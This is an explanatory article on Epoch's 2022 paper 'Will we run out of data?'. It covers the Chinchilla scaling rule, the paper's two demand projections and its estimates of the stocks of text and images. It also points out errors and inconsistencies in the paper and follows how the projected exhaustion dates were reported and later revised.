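# Epoch's 2022 paper "Will we run out of data?" and its projected exhaustion dates

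## The question in 2022 and the growth of training datasets

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated when the datasets used to train AI models would grow as large as the supply of text and images. Pablo Villalobos, Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Tamay Besiroglu, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho wrote it at Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research organisation that collects figures on the inputs to machine learning. They posted it to the preprint server arXiv in October 2022, and Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) summarised it on Epoch's website on 10 November in *Will we run out of ML data?*. The paper projected that high-quality text (books, papers, news, code and other filtered writing) would run out before 2026, low-quality text (the paper's term for the whole stock of text, including unfiltered web pages and social media) between 2030 and 2050, and images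 between 2030 and 2060.

The forecast compares the size of the largest training dataset with the stock of existing data, and the exhaustion date is the year in which the two curves meet. To draw the demand curve, which tracks dataset size, Epoch used its own database of past models and a scaling law that another group had published seven months earlier.

### Words, tokens and unlabelled data

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to annotate it. Researchers call this unlabelled data, and almost any digital writing can in principle be used. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. One token is about 0.75 English words, so a trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words.

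Villalobos and colleagues define dataset size as the number of unique datapoints a model trains on, counting words for text and images for vision. Epoch explained in a working document, *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, that it preferred words to tokens because token counts depend on how a developer splits text, and older language systems split it very differently from today's. The units are crude, since a thumbnail and a 4K photograph each count as one image, and a number of words can't be converted into an equivalent number of images. For text, Epoch wrote in the same document, "we only strive to be within the right order of magnitude" (a factor of ten).

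### Chinchilla and the square-root rule

Before 2022, developers had little reason to worry about running out of training text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had found that a model's prediction error falls according to power laws as model size, data and computing power increase. They advised using most of any extra computing power to train a model with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens. MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on slightly less text than either.

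Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice in March 2022. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find out how best to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. They estimated the answer by three routes. In one they trained models of set sizes for different lengths of time and picked out, for every budget, the run with the lowest error. In another they fixed nine budgets, varied the size of the model within each, and located the bottom of the resulting valley. They also fitted a formula for the error, L, to all the runs:

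L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that even a perfect model would make. The other two terms are the extra error from too small a model and too little data. If the best D for a computing budget C grows as C^b, the three methods gave b = 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP). If N and D grow in proportion, C grows as the square of either one, so D ∝ √C, an exponent of one half. A hundred times the compute then calls for ten times the data and a model ten times as large. The usual rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives, is 20 tokens per parameter. With that ratio, D ≈ √(C/0.3), which is about 1.4 trillion tokens for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP.

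Hoffmann and colleagues trained that model and named it Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates suddenly made data look scarce. They implied that a model of GPT-3's size should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times what GPT-3 used. A model with a trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. These are long extrapolations. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and every run in their analysis used less than one full pass through its data. The second limit matters for Epoch's use of the rule, because the rule concerns tokens processed, which equal dataset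 size only if the model sees each token once. Later work has left the proportional rule roughly in place, though *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the data are better.

### An error in footnote 9

In footnote 9, Villalobos and colleagues incorrectly write that the older scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues advised five times more data for every tenfold increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues report that the best model size grows about fivefold for each tenfold increase in compute, while the data processed grows only twofold. Their exponents give increases of 5.4 times for parameters (10^0.73) and 1.9 times for tokens (10^0.27). Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the law the same way, with increases of 5.5 times for model size and 1.8 times for data.

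The most likely explanation is a swap of the two factors. Another possible explanation is that Kaplan and colleagues mention a fivefold increase in data, but that figure goes with an eightfold increase in model size and concerns how to avoid overfitting (a model learning the quirks of its training set). Even that requirement comes to only about 3.5 times the data for each tenfold increase in compute.

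The mistake doesn't affect the projections, which use the Chinchilla rule, but it misrepresents the history. Under D ∝ √C, ten times the compute needs 3.2 times the data. If the earlier advice had been a factor of five, Chinchilla would have slowed the growth in demand for text, and the 2022 worry about running out would make no sense. In fact, the recommended increase in data for a tenfold increase in compute rose from a factor of less than 2 to more than 3, and the starting point was also much higher. At Gopher's compute budget, the formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives between 300 and 400 billion tokens, about a quarter of what Chinchilla used.

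Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement largely to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly training steps shrink. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for all their models. This made shorter runs perform worse than they could have, so extra data seemed less useful relative to extra parameters.

### The forerunner

The first widely read statement of the problem was "chinchilla's wild implications", a July 2022 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who argued from the new scaling law that training data would soon become the bottleneck for large language models. According to Villalobos and colleagues, nostalgebraist could account for only about 1.6 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on.

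A ratio like that gives no date, because it compares one model with one tally of text, and both were going to grow. The Epoch paper added a growth rate for the datasets, probabilistic models of how the stock of data accumulates, and a distribution of years in which datasets might become as large as the stock. It also extended the question to images.

### The historical projection

The simpler of the paper's two forecasts of demand extrapolates the past growth of training datasets. Epoch had compiled a database of over 200 machine learning models. To be included, a model had to have a paper with more than 1,000 citations, advance the state of the art, have clear historical importance or be deployed in an important setting. For each domain, Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size over time.

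| | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the database | 79 | 55 |
| Growth, orders of magnitude a year | 0.22 [0.18; 0.28] | 0.09 [0.08; 0.11] |
| Doubling time in the paper, months | 15.8 [11.2; 20.9] | 41.5 [30.4; 48.3] |
| Largest dataset | FLAN, 1.87 trillion words | JFT-3B, 3 billion images |

Text datasets had been growing by about 66% a year and image datasets by about 23%. At the central doubling times, the largest text dataset would grow by a factor of roughly 190 in ten years, and the largest image dataset by a factor of seven. Uncertainty in the growth rate compounds quickly, so the ten-year factor for text ranges from about 50 at the slow end of the interval to nearly 1,700 at the fast end.

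I̶t̶ is doubtful that one line describes the language data well.

Epoch fitted its trend to data from 1990 to 2022. Some notable systems early in that period trained on fewer than 200,000 words, while nearly every notable model after 2016 trained on more than 100 million. Epoch noticed that growth appeared to be faster after 2014 but did not trust the smaller sample enough to use it. That choice was defensible in 2022, but it lowered the projected growth rate. Epoch AI later estimated that language datasets grew by a factor of 3.7 a year.

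The vision trend is even less reliable. Around a third of the vision models between 1998 and 2016 trained on just two datasets, MNIST and ImageNet, so for much of that period the trend reflects which benchmarks researchers shared more than how many images a model could use. Then a few very large datasets appeared, with almost none between one million and 100 million images. At 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, growth from ImageNet's 1.28 million images to the 3 billion in JFT-3B, a Google dataset, should have taken 37 years, but it took about a decade. Either JFT-3B is an outlier and the projection starts too high, or it belongs to a new, steeper trend and the projection's slope is too low.

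Epoch's recorded dataset sizes also do not always match its definition of dataset size. For GPT-3, *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* counts the whole training corpus of 499 billion tokens and records it as 374 billion words, although the model processed only 300 billion tokens. The difference is larger for LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, for which Epoch lists 1.6 trillion words, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 168 billion training tokens. At the historical growth rate of text datasets, a tenfold error in the starting size moves an exhaustion date by about four and a half years.

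### The compute projection

More fundamentally, Villalobos and colleagues write in Epoch's summary that continuing the historical trend is "likely to be misleading", because an abnormally large increase in compute over the previous decade had supported it. Their second forecast therefore starts from projected compute budgets for training and uses D ∝ √C to calculate how much data would be compute-optimal in each year.

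The compute budgets come from Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends in machine learning* (2022). Since about 2010, the compute used to train milestone models had doubled every six months. Before that, it had doubled roughly every 20 months, the pace associated with Moore's law. Spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely, so Epoch assumed that growth would gradually return to the slower rate. It considered three scenarios, in which the six-month doubling lasts about 8, 12 or 18 more years, and weighted them 75%, 20% and 5% by its own best guess. Across 10,000 simulated paths, the median for the largest training run in 2025 was 10^25.9 FLOP, about 140 times Chinchilla's budget. By the square-root rule, a run of that size would use about twelve times Chinchilla's data, or 16 trillion tokens.

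A footnote in the data paper adds that the compute forecast includes scenarios of spending up to 1% of GDP on a single training run. For the United States in 2021, that would have been about $233 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*. The compute forecast does not separately estimate how much anyone would be willing to pay, and it describes its figures as "projections, not predictions".

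Optimal dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so it takes twice as long to double. While compute doubles every six months, optimal data double every 12, somewhat faster than the historical 15.8 months for text. Once compute slows to doubling every 20 months, data double only every 40. For text, the compute projection is therefore ahead of the historical one at first and falls behind it later, which is why their exhaustion dates are very close for high-quality text but eight years apart for low-quality text. For images, the compute projection grows much faster than the historical one at first, then at almost exactly the same rate after the slowdown.

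This second method describes how developers should train to get the best model for their money, which they were not doing in 2022. Google's April 2022 model PaLM, which used more compute than any earlier language model in Epoch AI's list, was trained on about 580 billion words, roughly a quarter of the compute-optimal amount. Since then, some developers have deliberately used more data than is compute-optimal. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that they train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. Applying the method to images requires assuming that the scaling law also holds for them, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to text and code and did not test it on images.

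## How much text and how many images the paper estimated to exist

To project when growing datasets would exhaust the available data, Villalobos and colleagues also needed to know how much data existed and how fast it was accumulating. Recent studies of the internet's size gave a single total in bytes, without separating text from pictures and video, so the team built its own estimates from population figures, platform statistics and web archives.

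### How data accumulate

Most online text comes from ordinary users of social media, blogs and forums. Villalobos and colleagues model what these users produce in a year as a product of three factors:

data produced = human population × share of people online × average output per user

"Will we run out of data?" takes its population figures from United Nations projections. It models the share of people online as an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. The curve is fitted to historical data, in which the share rises from about 0% in 1990 to 50% in 2018 and over 60% by the time of the paper. The paper holds output per user constant, because output varies with culture, wealth and habit in ways it does not try to model. The stock of data at any date is everything produced up to then.

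In the paper's model, the total stock of text grows by about 7% a year in 2022 but only about 1% a year by 2100. The rate falls because each year's new text becomes smaller relative to the existing stock as the S-curve flattens and population growth slows.

"Will we run out of data?" tested its model by fitting three curves to the monthly number of submissions on the discussion site Reddit. An S-curve multiplied by an exponential matched the record better than either curve alone, especially in the later years. This is fairly weak support, because the combined curve can imitate either of the simpler ones and so could hardly have fitted worse, and because Reddit's own rise in popularity also affects the numbers. The test also doesn't measure how many words a typical user writes, which matters far more for the size of the stock of text.

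The paper assumes that text written professionally, by scientists, authors and software developers, grows with the world economy, at 4 to 5% a year, because rich countries have spent roughly 2% of GDP on research and development for two decades. The growth in scientific publications is consistent with this assumption.

### Five estimates of all text

"Will we run out of data?" built five separate models of the whole stock of text, which it calls low-quality data. The figures below are in trillions of words, with 90% intervals in brackets. The paper's caption mislabels them as estimates of high-quality data.

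| Model | Stock in 2022, trillion words | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | 146,000 [34,100; 428,000] | 5.2% |
| Internet users | 2,010 [647; 6,280] | 8.1% |
| Popular platforms | 441 [121; 1,460] | 8.1% |
| Indexed websites | 221 [52; 6,530] | not given |
| Common Crawl | 96 [45; 284] | 16.7% |
| Aggregate | 741 [69; 71,300] | 7.2% |

For the recorded speech model, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that each person says or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words per day. They assume that digital devices handle between 0.5% and 50% of those words, including phone calls and video meetings. Multiplying the extremes gives about 9,000 to 3.65 million words per person per year, but they use 160,000 to 2.6 million. In effect, they give little weight to a recorded share below 3 or 4%.

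The internet users model applies the three-factor formula directly, with 10,000 to 100,000 words per user per year. The example in a footnote is five ten-word text messages a day, which add up to almost 20,000 words a year, so the total also includes private messages.

One model in the paper adds up the words produced each year by three popular sources and scales the total to the whole internet. YouTube users upload about 500 hours of video a minute, which makes 0.13 to 1.3 trillion words a year if 5 to 50% of it contains speech. Some 7.5 million blog posts a day add 0.2 to 2 trillion. The paper's figure for Twitter is the largest, at 2 to 20 trillion, but the upper end is wrong, because 500 million tweets a day of 10 to 50 words each make about 1.8 to 9 trillion words a year. Epoch then assumed that these platforms account for 5 to 40% of the internet and arrived at 8.9 to 110 trillion words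 a year. If the calculation used the printed Twitter range, the mistake inflated the estimate by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the platforms' share.

Common Crawl is an open archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. Its monthly crawls contained 5 to 10 terabytes of compressed text, and about half the addresses in each crawl were new. Epoch used these figures to estimate that the archive gained 8.3 to 44 trillion new words a year. The model's high growth rate reflects how fast the archive collects pages, which may differ from how fast people write them.

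The indexed websites model multiplies the tens of billions of pages in search engines by 500 to 50,000 words per page. The upper figure looks far too high, because the average Common Crawl document in The Pile, a public training dataset, is 4.33 kibibytes, or just under 900 words. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, with a range of 10 to 1,000 trillion words in its appendix but an upper limit of 6,530 trillion in its table.

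The aggregate estimate has a median of 741 trillion words, and the upper limit of its 90% interval is about a thousand times the lower limit. That upper limit is below the median of the recorded speech model, so the aggregation evidently gives that model little weight. The authors attribute the high end to the two "highly theoretical" models they trust least.

"Will we run out of data?" estimates that about 100 trillion words are very likely available to a single rich company such as Google, and about 1,000 trillion to all the large technology companies together. Reaching about 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort lasting years, with practices such as recording every text message, phone call and video meeting, which the paper describes as far outside what is politically acceptable. The median estimate of 741 trillion words is therefore much closer to what the large technology companies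 have together than to what any one developer could use. At the historical growth rate, text datasets would grow from 100 trillion to 741 trillion words in about four years.

It is also unclear which languages the estimate covers. In Epoch's summary, Villalobos and colleagues describe it as the stock of English-language text, but the inputs cover the world's population, all tweets and all of Common Crawl. In their 2024 revision, they put English at around 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, so an English-only figure would probably be less than half as large.

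### What counts as high-quality text

Developers preferred to train on books, papers and selected web pages rather than a random sample of all this writing, because models trained on such text performed better. Villalobos and colleagues knew of no research on the trade-off between quality and quantity, so they estimated the stock of high-quality text separately and defined "high-quality" by what developers chose to use.

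The working definition of high-quality text in "Will we run out of data?" is text that has passed some filter for usefulness or quality. For papers, news and open-source software, the filter is a professional standard, such as peer review. For Wikipedia, it is the community of editors, and for filtered web pages, it is readers' approval, such as upvotes on a Reddit post that links to the page.

This definition sorts text by origin, but quality can vary a lot within one kind of source. Developers' automatic filters have a similar weakness, because they typically score web pages by their resemblance to sources like Wikipedia and books, as Longpre, Yauney and colleagues explain in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). The distinction is still real. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text, and found that removing low-scoring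 pages substantially improved performance even though it left less data.

The paper drew on the make-up of The Pile, DeepMind's MassiveText and the training data for Google's PaLM. It summarises them as about 50% user-generated web text, 15 to 20% books, 10 to 20% scientific papers, and less than 10% each of code and news, but the datasets differ widely. Scientific papers have a weight of about 27% in *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), while the published breakdowns of the other two datasets have no category for them. Books make up 30% of the MassiveText mixture in the Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, but 13% of PaLM's data.

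### From books, papers and code to nine trillion words

Epoch estimated the amounts of code, papers and books, assumed that these made up 30 to 50% of all high-quality text, and scaled up to estimate the total. It used this method because it could not count high-quality web text directly.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the public repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting site, hold between 21 and 65 terabytes, of which about a quarter is current source code and the rest is stored history. At 200 billion "words" per terabyte, the current source code comes to about 1.1 to 3.3 trillion words. They report a wider range, 0.32 to 4.2 trillion, perhaps because the amount of stored history varies greatly between repositories.

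The estimate for scientific articles starts from the 114 million in English that were on the web in 2014. Growth of 50% since then would bring the total to up to 170 million, which at 6,000 words each is about a trillion words. The paper's range is 0.6 to 1 trillion words.

The amount of text in books was harder to estimate, and the paper used two methods. The first divides the number of books published each year, about 2.6 million, by the growth rate to get the total ever published, of which perhaps 2 to 20% exist in digital form. A note in the appendix about the publishing figure reads, "I don't trust this estimate." The second method starts from the 12 million e-books in Amazon's Kindle store and the 20 million books in the Internet Archive's digital library, which suggest a total of 10 to 30 million. Averaging the two methods, at 100,000 words a book, gives 0.62 to 1.8 trillion words.

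The ranges for books, papers and code add up to 1.5 to 7 trillion words. Dividing by their assumed share of the total gives 3 to 23 trillion if every input is at its extreme. The paper's estimate is 9 trillion words, with a narrower interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion because the extremes are unlikely to all occur together. At a 40% share, books, papers and code make up 3.6 trillion of those words. The other 5.4 trillion is mostly web text that nobody had counted.

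The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed share. The table below keeps the 3.6 trillion words fixed and applies the shares in the paper's three datasets. The figures come from Gao and colleagues for The Pile, Hoffmann and colleagues for MassiveText, and Longpre and colleagues for PaLM.

| | The Pile | MassiveText | PaLM's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 15.0% | 30% | 13% |
| Papers | 26.8% | none listed | none listed |
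| Code | 7.6% | 4% | 5% |
| Together | 49.4% | 34% | 18% |
| Implied high-quality stock, trillion words | 7 | 11 | 20 |

PaLM's share is well outside the assumed 30 to 50%, even though the assumption was based partly on PaLM's data, one of three datasets used. Leaving papers out of the calculation for the two datasets that don't list them lowers their results to about 8 and 16 trillion words, but the results still vary. By Longpre and colleagues' breakdown, books, papers and code made up only 11.5% of the training data for LLaMA, which Meta released a few months after the paper. With that share, the same method would give 31 trillion words, nearly twice the upper limit of the paper's interval.

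A more serious problem is that these shares reflect how developers chose to mix their training data, not how much text of each kind exists. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, reports that its developers tuned the proportions of MassiveText to get the best performance on downstream tasks. Chinchilla's training used only 13% of the available GitHub code but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Gao and colleagues likewise repeated the sources they considered better. A developer's choice to take 30% of its text from books doesn't mean the world has only a little over twice as much good text outside books.

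The paper estimates that indexed websites contain 221 trillion words, so 5.4 trillion words of good web text would be only about 2.4% of the total. If a tenth of the indexed web were good enough, the web alone would provide 22 trillion words. The paper lists better methods of extracting good text from poor sources among the reasons its forecast might fail, and its 2024 revision treats 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text as usable.

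The count of books may be too low as well. Ten months before the Epoch paper, *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), also from DeepMind, listed 3.4 trillion tokens of English books in MassiveText. That is about 2.6 trillion words in one company's collection, while the Epoch paper's maximum for all digitised books is 1.8 trillion. DeepMind's collection may contain many duplicates, since the figure covers 20 million documents and Hoffmann and colleagues list only 4 million books. Taken at face value, the figure would raise the central estimate from 9 trillion words to between 12 and 13 trillion.

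The paper also has a smaller inconsistency about growth. Its method section says that filtered web content and Wikipedia should grow with the number of internet users, but its final estimate applies the slower growth of the world economy to all high-quality text. The difference is minor over two or three years, but over ten years the stock would grow by about half at 4% a year and more than double at 8%.

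### Images

The image estimate uses two models, the first of which counts what people post on popular platforms. Villalobos and colleagues treat each second of YouTube video as one image and assume that 10 to 50% of the footage is usable, which gives 120 to 620 billion images a year. For social media, they start from the 3.2 billion pictures shared daily in 2015 on Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook, and extrapolate to between 5 and 20 billion a day. They divide this by 5 to 15 because people share the same picture more than once, which leaves 170 billion to 1 trillion new images a year. They then add the YouTube and social media figures and project backwards using the number of internet users, which gives a stock of 9.5 trillion images.

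The second model uses a forecast by the market research firm Rise Above Research and gives a stock of 1.3 trillion images. Epoch seems to have misread the forecast by a factor of about ten. The paper's appendix gives 50 to 200 billion images for 2022, whereas its 2024 revision cites the same forecast for a couple of trillion pictures taken a year. In an article for the photo software company Mylio, Nina Pantic reports Rise Above Research's figure of just under 7 trillion photos in storage in 2020. Many of those are presumably private, but the total is more than five times the model's 1.3 trillion.

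The combined estimate has a median of 4.36 trillion images but a 90% interval of 8.11 to 23 trillion, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The lower limit may be a typo for 0.811 trillion, which would be reasonable for a mixture of the two models. However, the paper repeats 8.11 trillion in its list of main findings. It also describes the stock as three to four orders of magnitude larger than the largest dataset, a description that fits the printed interval better. The text doesn't show which number is wrong.

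Villalobos and colleagues did not divide images into high and low quality because they knew of no good way to do so beyond crude measures such as resolution. They cite a comparison of image-text models in which no single training dataset gave the best robustness across all the tests. In Epoch's summary, they add that they spent less time on the image models and advise readers to treat the results as lower bounds. The apparent tenfold misreading supports treating the estimate of existing images that way. Developers might still be able to obtain fewer images than estimated, since the platform count includes pictures sent privately on WhatsApp.

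## The projected dates and how they were reported

Villalobos and colleagues calculated six exhaustion dates, one for each combination of three data stocks and two demand curves. Each entry below gives the median and, in brackets, the 90% interval. The years are decimal, so 2024.5 means the middle of 2024.

| | Historical projection | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 [2023.55; 2025.75] | 2024.1 [2023.2; 2025.3] |
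| Low-quality text | 2032.4 [2028.4; 2039.2] | 2040.5 [2034.6; 2048.9] |
| Images | 2046 [2037; 2062.8] | 2038.8 [2032.0; 2049.8] |

### Why the methods agree on one date and differ on the others

For high-quality text, the two medians are only five months apart. The estimated stock was less than five times the size of the largest dataset, so developers would use it up within about three years under either projection, before the assumed slowdown in the growth of computing power made much difference.

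The whole stock of text was about 400 times the size of the largest dataset, and it was still growing. Datasets would have to double between eight and nine times to match even the existing stock. That would take long enough for the slowdown to matter, so the compute projection gives a date eight years later than the historical one.

For images, the compute projection arrives first, by seven years, because the slow historical trend never makes up its early lead.

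Two of the later dates are hard to reproduce from the published inputs. The largest dataset had 3 billion images, and it would have to double about 10.5 times to reach the median stock of 4.36 trillion. At the historical rate of one doubling every 41.5 months, that would take 36 years, until the late 2050s, even if the stock stopped growing in 2022. The fastest growth rate in the paper's interval still gives 2048 or 2049. The printed median of 2046 is earlier than both results and looks more than a decade too early.

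The other doubtful date is the compute projection for low-quality text. Epoch AI's compute forecast has a median of 10^28.67 FLOP for the largest training run in 2030 and 10^32.42 FLOP in 2040. Those runs would need about 300 trillion and 22,000 trillion words under the Chinchilla rule. A stock of 741 trillion words growing by 7% a year would reach roughly 1,200 trillion in 2030, so datasets should overtake it in the mid-2030s, about five years before the printed median of 2040.5. The eight-year gap between the two methods' dates may therefore be too large. The data paper's projection may have used slower compute growth than the published forecast, for instance because of a spending limit.

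### One date worked by hand

The date for high-quality text is much easier to check. The following is a reconstruction and does not appear in the paper. The largest text dataset had about 2 trillion words and the stock about 9 trillion, a ratio of 4.5, and datasets had been doubling every 15.8 months:

log₂(4.5) = 2.17 doublings
2.17 × 15.8 months = 34 months, or 2.9 years

The result depends on when the count begins. The 2-trillion-word dataset belonged to FLAN, a Google language model that Wei, Bosma and colleagues first described in September 2021 in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. Counting from that month gives mid-2024, which matches the median in "Will we run out of data?" But Villalobos and colleagues also describe 2 trillion words as the maximum "as of October 2022", and counting from then gives August 2025. The stock's 4% annual growth adds only two or three months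 in either case.

FLAN is also a slightly awkward starting point because the calculation compares its dataset, which was of mixed quality, with a stock of filtered text. Wei and colleagues built FLAN by fine-tuning a 137-billion-parameter model that Google had trained on 2.49 trillion tokens. At 0.75 words per token, that is the 1.87 trillion words in Epoch's database. The text consisted of web documents, some containing computer code, along with dialogue and Wikipedia, and about 10% of it was not in English. Dialogue is closer to the social media posts that the paper counts as low-quality than to books or papers. If only half of FLAN's data counted as high-quality, the projected date would be one doubling time, or 15.8 months, later.

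The projected date depends little on the size of the stock. By the same arithmetic, doubling the stock delays exhaustion by only 15.8 months. Even the 31 trillion words implied by the make-up of LLaMA's training data, more than three times the paper's estimate, would add only about two years and four months. Critics could therefore be right that the stock estimate is far off, and the date could still fall in the 2020s if datasets kept growing at the historical rate.

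### Different ranges in the same paper

The paper gives several date ranges outside its table. The headline ranges (before 2026, 2030 to 2050, and 2030 to 2060) roughly cover both projections' intervals. Elsewhere, the paper puts the exhaustion of high-quality text between 2023 and 2027, or by 2027, although neither of the table's intervals for high-quality text extends past 2025.

For low-quality text, Villalobos and colleagues give an exhaustion range of 2030 to 2050 in their list of main findings but 2030 to 2040 in their conclusion. The shorter range fits only the historical projection and excludes even the median of the compute projection, 2040.5. For images, they end the range at 2060 in some places and 2070 in another.

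Two journalists could both quote the paper accurately and still report exhaustion dates ten years apart, even though the calculation was the same.

### What the authors did not claim

The paper's exhaustion dates come from extending two trends. In Epoch's summary, Villalobos and colleagues write that all their conclusions rest on the "unrealistic assumptions" that current trends in the use and production of data will continue and that there will be no major innovations in data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of data. The 90% intervals cover uncertainty within the forecasting model, such as uncertainty about the size of the data stock and the growth rate of datasets. They don't cover uncertainty about whether the forecasting model itself is right, which the summary describes as very high.

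"Will we run out of data?" suggests that the date when the curves meet might mark a change in the main constraint on progress, from computing power to data, rather than an end to progress. The paper treats this change as important because it attributes around half of the recent improvement in language models to more training data, so a shortage could slow progress. Switching to lower-quality text might help, but according to the paper it probably would not avoid a slowdown completely, because compute also limits how much text a model can process.

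The paper lists several developments that could invalidate the dates:

- Models might learn more from the same data. Epoch's summary mentions models that look up text in a database as they work, and EfficientZero, which learned to play Atari games from limited data.
- Compute might grow more slowly than projected, reducing the demand for data.
- The scaling laws might be wrong, as the one from Kaplan and colleagues had turned out to be only months earlier.
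- Models might learn from several kinds of data at once, or from synthetic data, which other models generate.
- Developers might find better ways to pick out good text from poor sources.

Most of these would delay exhaustion or make it matter less. An error in the scaling laws could move the date either way. "Will we run out of data?" describes data efficiency as especially promising because unlabelled data had never been scarce, so researchers had little reason to use it efficiently and had probably left many easy improvements untried.

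The summary also includes a forecast of the consequences, which received much less attention than the dates. Villalobos and colleagues estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. In the paper's model, the chance of exhausting even low-quality text by 2040 was more than 95% under the historical projection and just under half under the compute projection. They evidently thought developers would probably find a way around the shortage.

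The 20% figure was an informal estimate from a poll of some of Epoch's staff, whose answers the authors combined with a geometric mean. This gives more weight to low answers than an ordinary average does. For example, answers of 5% and 80% have a geometric mean of 20% but an average of 42.5%. The summary doesn't define a significant slowdown or give the number of people who answered. The estimate is about the growth of training compute, so a slowdown in AI progress for some other reason would not make it wrong.

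### Press coverage

Tammy Xu wrote about the paper for MIT Technology Review in November 2022 and interviewed several researchers. Teven Le Scao of the AI company Hugging Face said that developers of large language models were increasingly worried about running out of data. Swabha Swayamdipta of the University of Southern California suggested training on the same text more than once and reconsidering what counts as high quality. Epoch later revised its dates for both of these reasons. Percy Liang of Stanford University pointed to evidence that more efficient models could perform better without being larger.

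Some other coverage was less careful about the conditions. New Scientist's *AI chatbots could hit a ceiling after 2026* (2023) opened with a warning that high-quality text could run out within three years, "stalling AI progress", whereas the paper suggested only that progress might slow. The article's introductory line also left out the words "high-quality" and gave 2026 as the date by which the data for systems like ChatGPT would run out. It did not mention the much larger stock that the paper projected would last until at least 2030.

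The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave a fuller account in *Will We Have Enough Data?*. It explained how the supply and demand estimates worked, noted their large margins of error and mentioned developments that could make them wrong, such as self-driving cars producing huge amounts of video. It gave exhaustion dates of 2023 to 2027 for high-quality text and 2030 to 2040 for low-quality text, the ranges that fit the table least well. It also described lower-quality text as a way to gain "a few years", although the median dates for the two kinds of text are eight years apart in the historical projection and sixteen in the compute projection.

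In November 2023, The Conversation's *Researchers warn we could run out of data to train AI* repeated the paper's dates but applied the date for images to "low-quality image data", a category the paper did not have.

The dates received new attention in April 2024, when Villalobos told the Wall Street Journal that worries about running out of data resembled earlier fears of peak oil, the point after which world oil production would decline for good. New extraction methods had since made much more oil available, and Villalobos thought technical advances might similarly ease a data shortage.

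That month, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI published its annual survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. It reprinted the six dates with their intervals, labelled "Epoch, 2023" although they came from 2022. According to the report, computer scientists could use up high-quality text by 2024 and image data "by the late 2030s to mid-2040s". The range for images runs from one median date to the other, but the intervals for images in the table beside it run from 2032 to almost 2063.

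Epoch's 2022 projections were reported in 2024 as if they were a new warning about that year. *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024), published in Semafor, described "a Stanford study" predicting that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of 2024. Stanford had only reprinted Epoch's results, which Epoch was already preparing to replace. Quach also reported that the study's leader did not expect companies to feel a real shortage until at least the end of the decade. The leader was Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director and a co-author of the 2022 paper.

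Sevilla told Quach that Epoch had become less sure that models needed to train only on high-quality text, and that enough public data would remain "five or six years from now". Epoch was more optimistic because it now considered more text usable, even though Sevilla put the growth of training data at 200% a year, a tripling, compared with 66% in the 2022 paper's historical projection. Quach attributed the change to the analysts having initially considered only high-quality text. This is not quite right, since the 2022 paper also gave a much later date for low-quality text.

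### How the 2022 dates outlived their revision

Epoch published its new estimate in June 2024, projecting that models would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Epoch posted it as a new version of the 2022 paper, under the same arXiv number. A link without a version number now leads to the later paper, while ar5iv, a site that displays arXiv papers as web pages, shows the 2022 text. A citation that gives only the number therefore doesn't identify which forecast the writer used.

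The year 2026 added to the confusion because it appears prominently in both versions with nearly opposite meanings. The 2022 version projected that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026, while the 2024 version gave 2026 as the early end of an interval for all usable public text. Villalobos and colleagues also changed how they described the first forecast. In Epoch's article on the revision, they write that the 2022 paper predicted full use of high-quality text by 2024, which is the median, whereas the original headline result was "before 2026".

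Some reporters distinguished between the two forecasts. In *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*, O'Brien (2024) of the Associated Press reported the new projection and noted that Epoch's earlier paper had projected a sooner date, 2026.

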